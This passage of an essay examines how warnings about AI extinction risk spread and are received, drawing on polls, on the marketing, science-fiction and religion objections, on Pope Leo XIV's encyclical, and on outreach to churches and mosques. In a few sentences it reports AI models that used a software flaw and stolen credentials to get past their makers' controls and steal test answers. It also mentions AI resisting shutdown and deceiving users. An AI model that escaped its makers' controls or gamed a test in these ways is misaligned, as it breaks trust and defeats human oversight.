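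A less flattering explanation is an availability cascade, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described in 1999. People judge a danger as more likely when examples come to mind easily, and repetition makes a claim easier to recall. Some people then repeat the claim because they have come to believe it, and others because doubting it in public would make them look callous or foolish. Each repetition makes the claim more familiar, so it can seem more plausible without new evidence. As Lichtenberg notes, this can happen to a true warning as easily as to a false one, so the size of the reaction doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

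Coxon's supporters have a rival account, which paddo takes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. They describe a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they already held once enough others have spoken. This fits the replies from AI researchers, several of whom wrote that they had long thought the same. It fits the general public less well, since most people had no professional reason to keep quiet about AI. Both cascades may have happened at once in different groups.

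There may be no satisfying reason why this post spread and not another. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts split about 14,000 people into separate online groups, where they could listen to and download unknown songs and see their own group's download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise the hits differed from group to group. A campaign that copies Coxon's wording could easily get an audience like Sharma's. The incident and Hubinger's quick endorsement are the most likely contributors, but one case can't show how much either mattered.

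### Whether it changed public opinion

View counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind. The claim of a cascade is partly about belief, so testing it requires asking people the same question before and after 8 September, and few published polls come close to doing that.

In the best comparison, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. But someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer, because the question is about daily life. The same poll found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but it gives no earlier figure for that question.

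YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing human extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The surveys were three years apart, so the rise can't be credited to one week of news. A cascade across the whole public should have raised concern among conservatives too. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a gap between the parties, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious on 18–21 September.

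Comparing different polls is misleading. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) appeared eight days after Coxon's post, and its figure is ten points higher than the 53% in the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll. But fearing that AI could end humanity is a weaker belief than thinking it likely, which is what the earlier poll measured. Wording alone can produce much larger gaps. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI likely in a poll that ended on 3 June. That is about half the Yahoo/YouGov figure, even though both polls came before Coxon's post.

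Android Central (2025) reports that 61% of the Yahoo/YouGov respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have said both, which suggests that many people had no settled forecast and were agreeing with whatever sounded plausible.

Headlines about polls can exaggerate as much as headlines about warnings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity. People can think that possible without being terrified, and a single poll can't show the change that "now" suggests.

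The September polls give some idea of what people believed after weeks of this coverage. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, a worry much closer to Coxon's warning. When it asked what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Coxon's possible ban was temporary, but hardly any of the retellings had mentioned it.

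## Reaching secular audiences

Secular people tend to dismiss warnings about extinction from AI as marketing for AI companies, science fiction, or a religion in disguise. Religious people raise the same objections. All three are partly right, but none shows that the warnings are false.

### Who the secular audience is

PRRI's *Who Are Religiously Unaffiliated Americans?* reports that about 28% of Americans had no religious affiliation in 2025. This group includes atheists, agnostics and people who call their religion "nothing in particular". Their median age was 41, compared with 56 for white Christians, and 45% were liberal, compared with 16% of white Christians. If a poll finds that they feel differently about AI from other Americans, the cause may be their age or politics.

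Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In spring 2025 the firm and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, polled 1,067 likely US voters. They found that 71% of atheists were at least somewhat concerned about AI, compared with 72% of all voters. But the poll included only 90 atheists, so the figure for them has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

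The gap was wider on a law requiring companies to design AI to protect constitutional rights, which 63% of atheists and 48% of all voters strongly supported. Atheism may not explain this gap, because 59% of liberals and 65% of people with graduate degrees also strongly supported the law. Age worked the other way, with strong support from 64% of people aged 65 and over but only 40% of those under 30. To isolate the effect of atheism, a pollster would have to compare atheists with believers of the same party, age and education, and 90 atheists are too few for that.

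Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, so party could hardly explain a difference between religious and secular people on that question. But party could easily explain a difference on whether AI's risks are very serious, because YouGov found a 24-point gap between the parties on that in September 2026.

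Religious people may have an additional reason to dislike AI. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports that more religious people were more anxious about AI in a sample of 1,021 Chileans, and had more negative attitudes toward it in a sample of 411 religious Americans. An aversion to "playing God" may partly explain this. The American sample included no secular people, so it can't show how they differ from religious people.

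University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *New research shows God-believing ‘nones’ align closely with religious Americans* reports the sociologist Philip Schwadel's finding that unaffiliated people who believe in God are more likely than other unaffiliated people to support school prayer and the death penalty, and less likely to want more spending on scientific research. An appeal to the authority of science may therefore suit some of this audience much better than others.

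### "It is marketing"

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the case for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. Tobacco companies fought regulation by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have found a different way, which is to talk about enormous future dangers. The argument has three premises, and many people who repeat it add a conclusion:

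1. Talk of extinction helps AI companies, because it makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control their products.
2. Executives talk about extinction for that reason.
3. Politicians responded in ways that suited the companies.
4. Therefore the public should not believe the warnings.

The first premise has some merit, because a warning that a product could overpower humanity is also a claim that the product is powerful. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a scheme for classifying opinions about AI, places "Hype" and "Doom" together on capability and speed of progress, and separates them only by whether the expected results are good or bad. An investor can believe the warning's claim about capability and ignore the rest.

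Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that Amodei's warnings reassure corporate buyers and investors but put off everyone else. She compares AI companies to airlines, which learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertisements because it reminded passengers of crashes. An Anthropic television advertisement showed a burning house and rows of tombstones, and Sam Altman thought it was satire. Gioino has no sales figures, and the polls she cites can't show that Amodei made the public distrustful. Amodei attributes the distrust to the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised.

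The evidence for the second premise is weaker. Kayser-Bril says that Elon Musk and other executives signed a March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium and then did not observe it. Musk did announce a new AI company that July, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the letter. Kayser-Bril also wrongly attributes the May 2023 extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety published it, and Kayser-Bril's account omits two other signatories, Hinton and Bengio, whom the theory has most trouble explaining.

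To support the third premise, Kayser-Bril notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in September 2023, praised the companies' voluntary rules moments later and then pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. But the Act the EU adopted in 2024 placed extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's 2021 draft. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests the related claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and finds that attention to those harms has held steady or grown. This is better evidence about institutions than a survey experiment can give, but nobody knows how much attention present harms would have received if no one had mentioned extinction.

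Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. A burglar-alarm salesman profits from fear of burglary, but burglary is still a real risk. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture, long before anyone had an AI model to sell, that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how "bootleggers and Baptists" both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists from conviction. Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI in 2023. It describes well how companies might exploit a warning, but the Baptists in it are sincere, and it doesn't show whether they are right.

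Many of the people who warn about extinction have no company to promote, or gave up or risked something to speak. Hinton left Google and said this let him talk freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to promise not to criticise it, and so risked losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take them. Such people can have other interests, since nonprofits need donors and authors want to sell books, but these interests don't give them a reason to promote AI.

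A sceptical listener can learn more from the policy being demanded than from guesses about motives. A licence that only the largest companies could afford would benefit those companies, but a ban on superintelligence would stop them from building what they are spending the most money on.

### Who should speak

People are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read statements attributed to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, but at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. A listener who thinks talk of doom helps sell AI will see an executive's warning as self-interested, which may be part of the reason the executives did badly with conservatives in Engagious' dial test.

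Departing employees have an advantage here because they usually give something up by quitting, though not always much. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, publicly complaining about safety, then joined Anthropic, and is listed as an Anthropic employee among the signers of a July 2026 statement. A campaign that presents someone as having given up a stake should check where that person works now.

Both executives and ordinary staff signed that statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. An early version lists 1,171 employees of AI companies, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that automated AI research could lead to progress that "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control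 the resulting systems", and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing such research.

This statement is so careful that it is vague as a risk message. It gives a cause (AI that does AI research) and a rough likelihood ("a real risk"), but no date, and it never mentions extinction. It asks for the means to slow down rather than a slowdown itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers and reported that "they don't want a pause". Some signers clearly want more than the shared text asks for. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

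The statement only partly answers the marketing objection. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was itself a warning. But the signers still draw salaries from their employers, and their request requires nothing of those employers for now. The employers do have a respectable reason for not slowing down alone, since a less cautious competitor could take the lead. A cynic would say they want the government to restrain their competitors. The statement is best used as evidence for the modest claim that many people who build AI think the world may need to slow it down and currently can't.

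Independent scientists seem obvious messengers for secular audiences, especially if they can speak for a consensus. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on this. Messages about scientific agreement made people think that more scientists agreed. This led to more favourable beliefs and more hope, which in turn increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. Hope mattered more among people who thought scientists work together effectively, and beliefs mattered more among those who doubted it.

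These experiments tested support for beneficial AI, and a message that leads people to support research by making them hopeful is little guide to the effect of one meant to worry them. Research on climate change, where the consensus is about a danger, is a closer comparison, but its results are not very encouraging. In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, telling people how many climate scientists agree corrected their estimates of that agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. It raised worry by only 0.05 standard deviations and did not directly increase support for public action. AI campaigners also have no comparable consensus on extinction to report.

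Families who have been harmed are credible for another reason, which is that nobody could accuse them of promoting AI. In September 2025, parents whose teenagers had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots testified to a US Senate subcommittee. But they were speaking about what chatbots had done to their children. A campaign that uses them to argue for a ban on superintelligence asks them to vouch for something they know no more about than their listeners do. Individual victims may also be less persuasive than campaigners assume. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 studies in 2016 and found that identifying a victim had only a slight effect on helping (a correlation of 0.05). A large replication of a classic experiment in 2023 found no effect on donations.

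### "It is science fiction"

A technology that appears in fiction can still become real. H. G. Wells published a novel about atomic bombs in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the following year, and later helped start the project that built the bomb.

Appearing in fiction doesn't make an event likely either. The better version of this objection is that writers choose events that make a good story, so people who have seen many robot uprisings in films may find one more plausible than they should. If so, campaigners who use the language of films are relying on fear that comes from fiction rather than evidence.

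An experiment on autonomous weapons suggests that borrowing from science fiction doesn't work very well. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, who describe the experiment on Good Authority, surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and found that calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't increase opposition to them. They also asked half the sample which science-fiction films and shows they had seen, and then asked about the weapons. The other half got the questions in the reverse order. Being reminded of the films first made no significant difference overall.

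The exception was keen science-fiction viewers, who opposed the weapons more than others did, and even more strongly if the film questions came first. The question order was varied experimentally, so the reminder probably did affect these fans, although results for a small subgroup are less reliable. Their greater opposition to begin with could have many causes. In 2022 Paul Brewer and colleagues found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI, so watching it doesn't simply make people fear machines. These findings also don't establish how people react to films in a warning about extinction, since most people already oppose letting machines decide whom to kill and don't need a film to persuade them.

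Fiction may be more useful for helping people think of harms than for frightening them. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared people who read stories, people who read and discussed them, and a control group. The researchers sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. In the control group, just three types made up 79% of the answers: worse health, loss of services or benefits, and invasion of privacy. To measure the variety of answers, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

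H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that fall into type i. H is zero if everyone names the same type of harm and about 4.09 if the answers are spread evenly over all 17 types.

| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.329 | 5.0 |
| Read stories | 2.927 | 7.6 |
| Read and discussed stories | 3.701 | 13.0 |

The last column is 2 to the power of H. Stories, and especially discussion, made people think of many more kinds of harm. They did not necessarily make people better at judging which harms are likely, and a story that makes an unlikely harm vivid could make their judgment worse.

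For a campaign, the safest time to name a film is when the audience is already thinking of it, as Engagious' participants were. The speaker can then explain where the film goes wrong. *The Terminator* is a bad film to volunteer, because it suggests that the danger is a machine that hates people, has a metal body and loses to a brave resistance. *2001: A Space Odyssey* is closer to what researchers worry about, since the computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it and who threaten its mission. An invented reply to a sceptic might be:

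> It does sound like *The Terminator*, but the AI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to steal the answers to a test, not acting out of anger at anyone.

Nolan describes how AI models stole the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. They found an unknown software flaw, got onto the open internet and used stolen credentials to reach the answers. The incident shows that a system can get past its makers' controls without the emotions that make films about AI seem silly.

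### "It is a religion"

Scholars noticed religious themes in predictions about AI well before most of the public had heard of extinction warnings. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci compared the predictions of technologists such as Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Both describe a flawed world that will soon give way to a perfect one, where people have new and better bodies. Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, did fieldwork among people who expected superintelligence and wrote in 2019 about their hope and despair.

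Critics in the technology world have been ruder. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued in a 2016 talk that believers in superintelligence had arrived at a god without starting from belief in one. In June 2023 Andreessen called the movement against AI risk a millenarian apocalypse cult. The movement's story clearly resembles a religious one. It has a being of almost unlimited power, a time when it will arrive, a small group who saw it coming, and a choice between paradise and destruction. Some members give up their careers to spread the news.

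Critics who compare AI warnings to earlier doomsday predictions make their strongest case when they point to the track record. People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. Many intelligent, sincere people believed them, so such beliefs must have an appeal that doesn't depend on evidence. The number of clever people who now fear AI is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it looks.

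The record of failed doomsday predictions is a fair reason for suspicion, but it is less informative than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Religious-sounding language also appears in warnings about real dangers. Atomic scientists have published a "Doomsday Clock" since 1947 to warn about nuclear weapons, which can destroy cities. Optimists use such language too, and Andreessen's own *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* repeats "We believe" much like a creed.

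A forecast differs from a prophecy in the kind of reasons behind it. Some claims in the case for extinction can be tested now, such as whether AI models deceive their users or resist being shut down. The final step, from such behaviour to everyone's death, can't be tested safely, and Barnett and colleagues' complaint about unfalsifiable stories applies most strongly to it. Forecasters can also show that they change their views in response to evidence. Kokotajlo pushed back his predicted date when progress looked slower, before the old date had passed.

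Critics sometimes reply that believers always move the date. The best-known evidence that people promote a prophecy harder after it fails is much weaker than its reputation. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger and two colleagues, reported that a flying-saucer group began recruiting eagerly after its predicted flood didn't come. But a 2025 study of the archives by Thomas Kelly found that the leader had recanted, the group had dissolved and the recruiting had stopped.

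The comparison with religion helps explain how people talk about AI. Singler collected tweets in which people called themselves "blessed by the algorithm", usually because a website had shown them something they liked or promoted their work. People apparently use religious words whenever a system is powerful and hard to understand, even when nobody is discussing extinction. The comparison also explains why the same person can move quickly from promising heaven to threatening hell, since both depend on the belief that superintelligence is coming.

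Campaigners who don't want to sound like preachers can say what would change their minds, for example, "I'd worry much less if someone could show that we can reliably control AI smarter than us." A cult leader would have trouble giving an answer like that. Leaving out stories of how they were converted to the cause would probably help too.

### How secular readers take religious language

The reception of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on AI, suggests that avoiding religious language altogether may be unnecessary. Secular writers mostly accepted its moral conclusions and set aside the theology. A contributor to Humanist Perspectives imagined humanists reading its call to rebuild a just world together and thinking, "that's our argument". *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, praised the Pope's views on the dignity of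 work and legal liability, but held that human uniqueness needs no theological foundation.

*Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age* (Cusack, 2026), published in the *Catholic Herald*, collects similar reactions from the press. *The Guardian* found "a humanity first message" that the secular world could support, while *The New York Times* called the encyclical "disappointingly mild". The secular blogger Matt Yglesias objected to its "superstitious mind/body dualism" but still thought it raised good points about some of the risks.

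These are professional writers, and the humanist contributor, a former historian of Catholicism, already knew the Church well. Politics may also have made secular readers more receptive to the encyclical. The Common Sense's *Pope Finds Stronger Support Among Atheists and Democrats Than Among Catholics* (2026) reports a YouGov/Economist poll from April, before the encyclical, when Leo was publicly criticising the US role in the Iran war. Atheists who liked him for opposing the war may have been inclined to like what he wrote about AI.

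The readers also took different messages from the encyclical. *Forbes* warned of "moral, social collapse", whereas TechCrunch thought the encyclical used AI only as a way to raise older problems. Cusack concludes that each reader found in it whatever they already feared about AI. None of the reactions he quotes treats the encyclical mainly as a warning about extinction, so they can't show how secular people would respond to a preacher who says AI might kill everyone.

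## Reaching religious audiences

Religious listeners judge a warning partly by whether it fits their beliefs about God, human beings and the end of the world. Campaigners have little evidence on how to write a warning that fits those beliefs. Polls show what some believers think of AI, and anecdotes show how people reacted to a few religious messages, but the only relevant experiment was about climate change.

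### What believers think of AI

Practising Christians in the United States are more likely than Americans in general to think AI does good, and just as likely to call it a threat. Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* reports polls of 1,514 US adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors a month later.

| Statement | All US adults | Practising Christians | Protestant pastors |
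|---|---|---|---|
| AI is making the world a better place | 53% | 62% | 55% |
| AI is improving my life | 53% | 66% | 59% |
| AI is a threat | 57% | 57% | 72% |

At least 23% of practising Christians must have said both that AI improves their lives and that it is a threat, since 66% and 57% add up to 123%. Daniel Copeland of Barna concludes that people find AI both more promising and more problematic as their faith deepens. The figures in the table support only the claim that they find it more promising. Age may also matter, because Barna found that mixed views were common among younger adults and rare among baby boomers. Barna produced the research with Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches.

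Pastors are warier of AI than their congregations are. Among pastors, 79% call AI biased, compared with 54% of practising Christians. A campaign may therefore find pastors easy to recruit but congregations harder to persuade. A pastor who denounces AI in general will be speaking to many people who welcome it.

Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2025 poll of 1,200 US Protestants who attend services at least once a month, found that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, including 67% of those with evangelical beliefs and 55% of the rest. This concern is different from the fear of losing control of AI. Some respondents may have been thinking of sermons written with ChatGPT, since 43% disagreed that there is nothing wrong with a pastor using AI to prepare a sermon.

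The same churchgoers were almost evenly split on whether they would value a sermon applying biblical principles to AI, with 42% saying they would and 43% saying they would not. Interest was highest among people aged 30 to 49 (53%) and lowest among those 65 and over (33%).

Believers also have complaints about AI that a secular campaigner might never think of. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) quotes David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, on studies of what chatbots recommend to people with personal problems. The chatbots suggested talking to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to a pastor, rabbi or imam.

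The polling on Catholics is weaker. ACS Technologies' *What Catholics have told us about AI* draws on a March 2026 survey of 1,500 people, of whom 21%, or about 315, were Catholic. Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) summarizes the survey as finding that Catholics accept AI as a tool for ministry but not as a substitute for human contact. ACS sells software to churches, so it has an interest in the finding that Catholics accept AI as a ministry tool.

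There is even less research on other religions and other countries. JPPI's *Voice of the Jewish People Index* (2026), a March survey by an Israeli think tank, found enthusiasm and curiosity about AI among Jews in Israel but concern among Jews in the United States. Where people live may affect their view of AI more than their religion does. No comparable poll of Muslims seems to exist. ISPU's *American Muslim Poll 2025* (2025) compares Muslims with several other religious groups, but focuses on voting, policy priorities and discrimination. For smaller traditions there are only interviews, such as those in *Good Faith Design* (2025) with 48 religious people and experts from 11 traditions. Interviewing four or five people per tradition can reveal what worries exist, but not how common they are.

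### The Pope's call to "disarm" AI

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, has 245 paragraphs, but much of the world encountered it through the single word "disarmed". The Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) contains his speech at the launch on 25 May, in which he said that AI "needs to be disarmed". He admitted that the word was strong and said he had chosen it because the moment needed "words capable of attracting attention".

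Paragraph 110 of *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026) defines disarming AI as freeing it from military, economic and "cognitive" competition, and rejecting the idea that whoever has the technical power also has the right to govern. Leo XIV then adds a disclaimer: "To disarm does not mean rejecting technology, but preventing it from dominating humanity." He also writes that technology is not "inherently evil", though it is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who design, finance, regulate and use it.

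The slogan "disarm AI" is a demand that doesn't specify a harm or who should do what. Someone unfamiliar with Leo's views could take it as a call to ban AI weapons, which is part of what he wants, or to switch AI off, which he rules out. Leo made the stronger readings more plausible by mentioning in his speech the Church's work for nuclear disarmament, which aims to eliminate the weapons. But in the next paragraph he compared AI to nuclear energy, which people can keep and use for good. He added two more caveats at the launch, "Disarming, however, is not enough" and "Let's not fear artificial intelligence", but neither is as easy to remember as "disarm".

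Many headline writers took the word he had offered them:

- Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* put it in quotation marks, which at least warns readers that it has a special sense. The article quotes Leo's reason for choosing the word but not his definition of it.
- Fox News' *Pope warns AI must be ‘disarmed’ to protect humanity* added a purpose, and its article reported that disarming alone is not enough.
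- Corre (2026), in *Magnifica humanitas*, a report for the French Catholic newspaper *La Croix*, picked out one word as the one that stands out and pointed readers to paragraph 110.
- *Pope Leo XIV Demands Disarmament of AI, Renounces Just War Doctrine* (2026), from the technology press, dropped the quotation marks and turned the verb into "disarmament", which sounds like arms control.

Other headlines emphasized different parts of the encyclical. The Associated Press' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* (2026) led with the most practical demand, although Leo writes that the issue goes beyond regulation. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) named a wrongdoer, and quoted the definition of "disarming" near the top of the story. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) led with the harms. Crux's *In the AI revolution,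 Leo XIV wants a third way* (2026), which placed him between *Terminator* and *Wall-E*, probably had the headline closest to the encyclical's balance of all these.

Readers could then attach their own causes to the slogan. PauseAI's *Let’s disarm AI, says Pope Leo* asks people to demand a pause in AI development and to sign the call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Leo asks for neither, though he does want an international framework to "curb the technological arms race". He also recommends "even, at times, a slower pace in adopting AI", but adopting AI more slowly is different from ceasing to develop it. Heatherington (2026), in *Acutis AI co-founder explores 'Magnifica Humanitas,' Pope's call for digital disciples*, took away almost the opposite message, that people should engage with the change AI brings rather than run from it. The text can support both readings.

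### How Catholics responded

Prominent Catholics mostly kept the caveat that the encyclical does not condemn AI. The National Catholic Reporter's *Catholic leaders weigh pope's AI encyclical* (2026) quotes Archbishop Edward Weisenburger of Detroit as saying, "The choice is not between accepting or rejecting advancements." The theologian Katharina Westerhorstmann also stressed that Leo does not condemn the technology. The National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’* (2026) found the same attitude among Catholics who work on AI. These people had studied the encyclical or had a professional reason to, whereas Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic who favours rapid AI development, had read "bits and pieces". He called them profound but committed himself to very little, observing that moral principles stay the same while their application changes.

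Some critics wanted a fiercer encyclical. In his essay *Magnifica Humanitas: The Encyclical That Almost Said No*, Engels thought the Church had backed away from the most important question. UnHerd's *Pope Leo’s encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) compared the encyclical unfavourably with Leo XIII's 1891 attack on a "small number of very rich men".

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical also left open which policies should follow. Flores (2026) reports in *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* that some Catholic policy experts hoped for laws on children's online safety and worker protection. By September, speakers at a Georgetown University event were describing the encyclical as moral guidance without policy steps, according to Catholic World Report's *Apostolic nuncio calls for ‘moral voice’ in AI development* (2026). Encyclicals normally omit such steps,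 and the omission lets Catholics of different parties accept this one, but campaigners who want a particular law have to argue for it separately.

Leo is a popular messenger. Hertzler-McCain (2026), in *Pope Leo is very popular, though partisan polarization is growing, survey finds*, reports that 78% of US Catholics viewed him favourably in June 2026 and 12% unfavourably. But they may like him without knowing what he wrote, and no published poll seems to have asked Catholics what they think "disarm" means.

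### What Leo left out

The encyclical doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of mental work), and it doesn't discuss biological weapons made with AI's help. It is mostly about what people do with AI and says very little about what AI might do outside their control. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) argues that this is the encyclical's great failure and compares parts of it to an AI ethics paper from 2022. The Vatican must have known about the subject, since its January 2025 document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, discussed AGI and catastrophic risk, and its adviser Paolo Benanti has warned against developing superintelligence without enough oversight.

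Leo may have had good reasons for the omission. Popes write encyclicals to last for generations, and a forecast about AI could look foolish within a few years. He also writes about harms people are suffering now. But the omission may mislead readers, because he insists that AI only imitates human intelligence and has no conscience, body or experience of love. Readers could conclude that AI will never be able to outperform or overpower people, which doesn't follow from those claims or from FrameWorks' definition of AI as not conscious.

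A campaigner can therefore honestly say that the Pope wants regulation, international limits on the AI race and human control over lethal weapons, but not that he warned of extinction or asked for a ban on superintelligence.

### The evangelical letter to President Trump

In May 2025, two evangelical leaders with ties to Donald Trump sent him an open letter about AI. Samuel Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's first inauguration, and Johnnie Moore, the founder of a public relations firm, had served on his evangelical board during the 2016 campaign. According to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, they supported AI tools that cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They told Trump that he was the world's leader "by Divine Providence" and urged him to consider setting up an ethical council.

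The distinction is clear, and it suits listeners who use AI and like it, but the disclaimer that comes with it is muddled. Moore and Rodriguez wrote of the AI race, "There is no alternative. We must win," before adding that victory must not come "at any cost". But the companies in that race are trying to build exactly the machines that the letter opposes. If America has no alternative to winning, Trump could reasonably read the letter as permission to carry on. Moore and Rodriguez probably needed some such sentence to get a hearing from a president who saw AI as a contest with China, but they may have gained his attention by conceding most of their demand.

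They also claimed that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary. A pastor who repeats this claim should expect disagreement. Many Christians believe that God made people to work, but in Genesis painful toil is a punishment, and plenty of believers imagine heaven as a rest from it.

### Courses for churches and mosques

Representatives of the Future of Life Institute passed the letter to journalists. The institute, which organised the pause letter, also has a project on traditional religions and pays for outreach to them. The largest outreach programme it funds is a pair of courses by AI and Faith, a network of scholars and technologists, and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank in California. IST (2025) announced the programme in October and said it planned to work with evangelical churches in Southern California and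 mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. The announcement does not give the size of the grant.

*Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, from IST and AI and Faith, offers one course for Christians and one for Muslims. The finished courses came out in November 2026. Each has five units that explain AI and discuss it through scripture and religious ethics. In the fifth unit, participants decide what to do with what they have learned, which may include joining public debates about policy.

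The organisers have published almost nothing about whether the courses work. They thank eight local partners for piloting the courses and name seven, including Lake Avenue Church in Pasadena, Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland and Zaytuna College, a Muslim college in Berkeley. The only result they report is that feedback helped them recommend session lengths of one to two hours per unit for Christians and an hour and a half to two hours for Muslims. They don't report how many people took part, what participants learned or whether any changed their minds. Up to ten hours of discussion could teach people far more about AI than a slogan can, but only people who are already interested are likely to sit through it.

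### Whose cause is it?

Believers might suspect that AI campaigners want churches' support because churches have many members. The Future of Life Institute was worried about superintelligence long before most congregations had heard of it. The institute now funds the courses, helped to publicise the evangelical letter and in June 2026 brought religious leaders together in Washington to discuss the encyclical. In an online discussion among people concerned about AI risk, one Christian wrote that nobody should try to manipulate religious beliefs they don't share in directions that suit them. The commenter said that doing so seemed dishonest and that the most thoughtful believers would notice.

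The organisers reply that they are giving religious people a say in decisions that others are making without them. IST argues that clergy often want to address AI but lack good material, and that AI is too important to be shaped without the moral traditions they represent. Some evidence supports this. The course website names the funder and tells groups that their members will probably disagree about what to do. IST's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026) introduces thirteen outside advisers from computer science, philosophy, theology and public policy. The IST staff who run the programme also belong to the communities it serves. Elizabeth Vish is active in a church, and Fatima Faisal Khan belongs to a Muslim community.

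Vish and Khan's account of the Washington meeting, *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (2026), reads like the work of people thinking for themselves. They liked the encyclical's phrase "digital sobriety", which reminded Khan of Islamic practices of restraint and Vish of the Christian idea of guarding one's mind. But they objected that it treats AI as a matter of personal habits, when some of the problems need national and global policy. A sceptic could answer that policy is exactly what the funder wants them to care about. The organisers' reply would be more convincing if they could point to a congregation that had taken the course and publicly disagreed with the institute.

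Having a believer deliver the message helps only if the believer also helped decide what it says. Otherwise, the choice of messenger raises the same doubt about honesty as moral reframing does.

### Five theological frames

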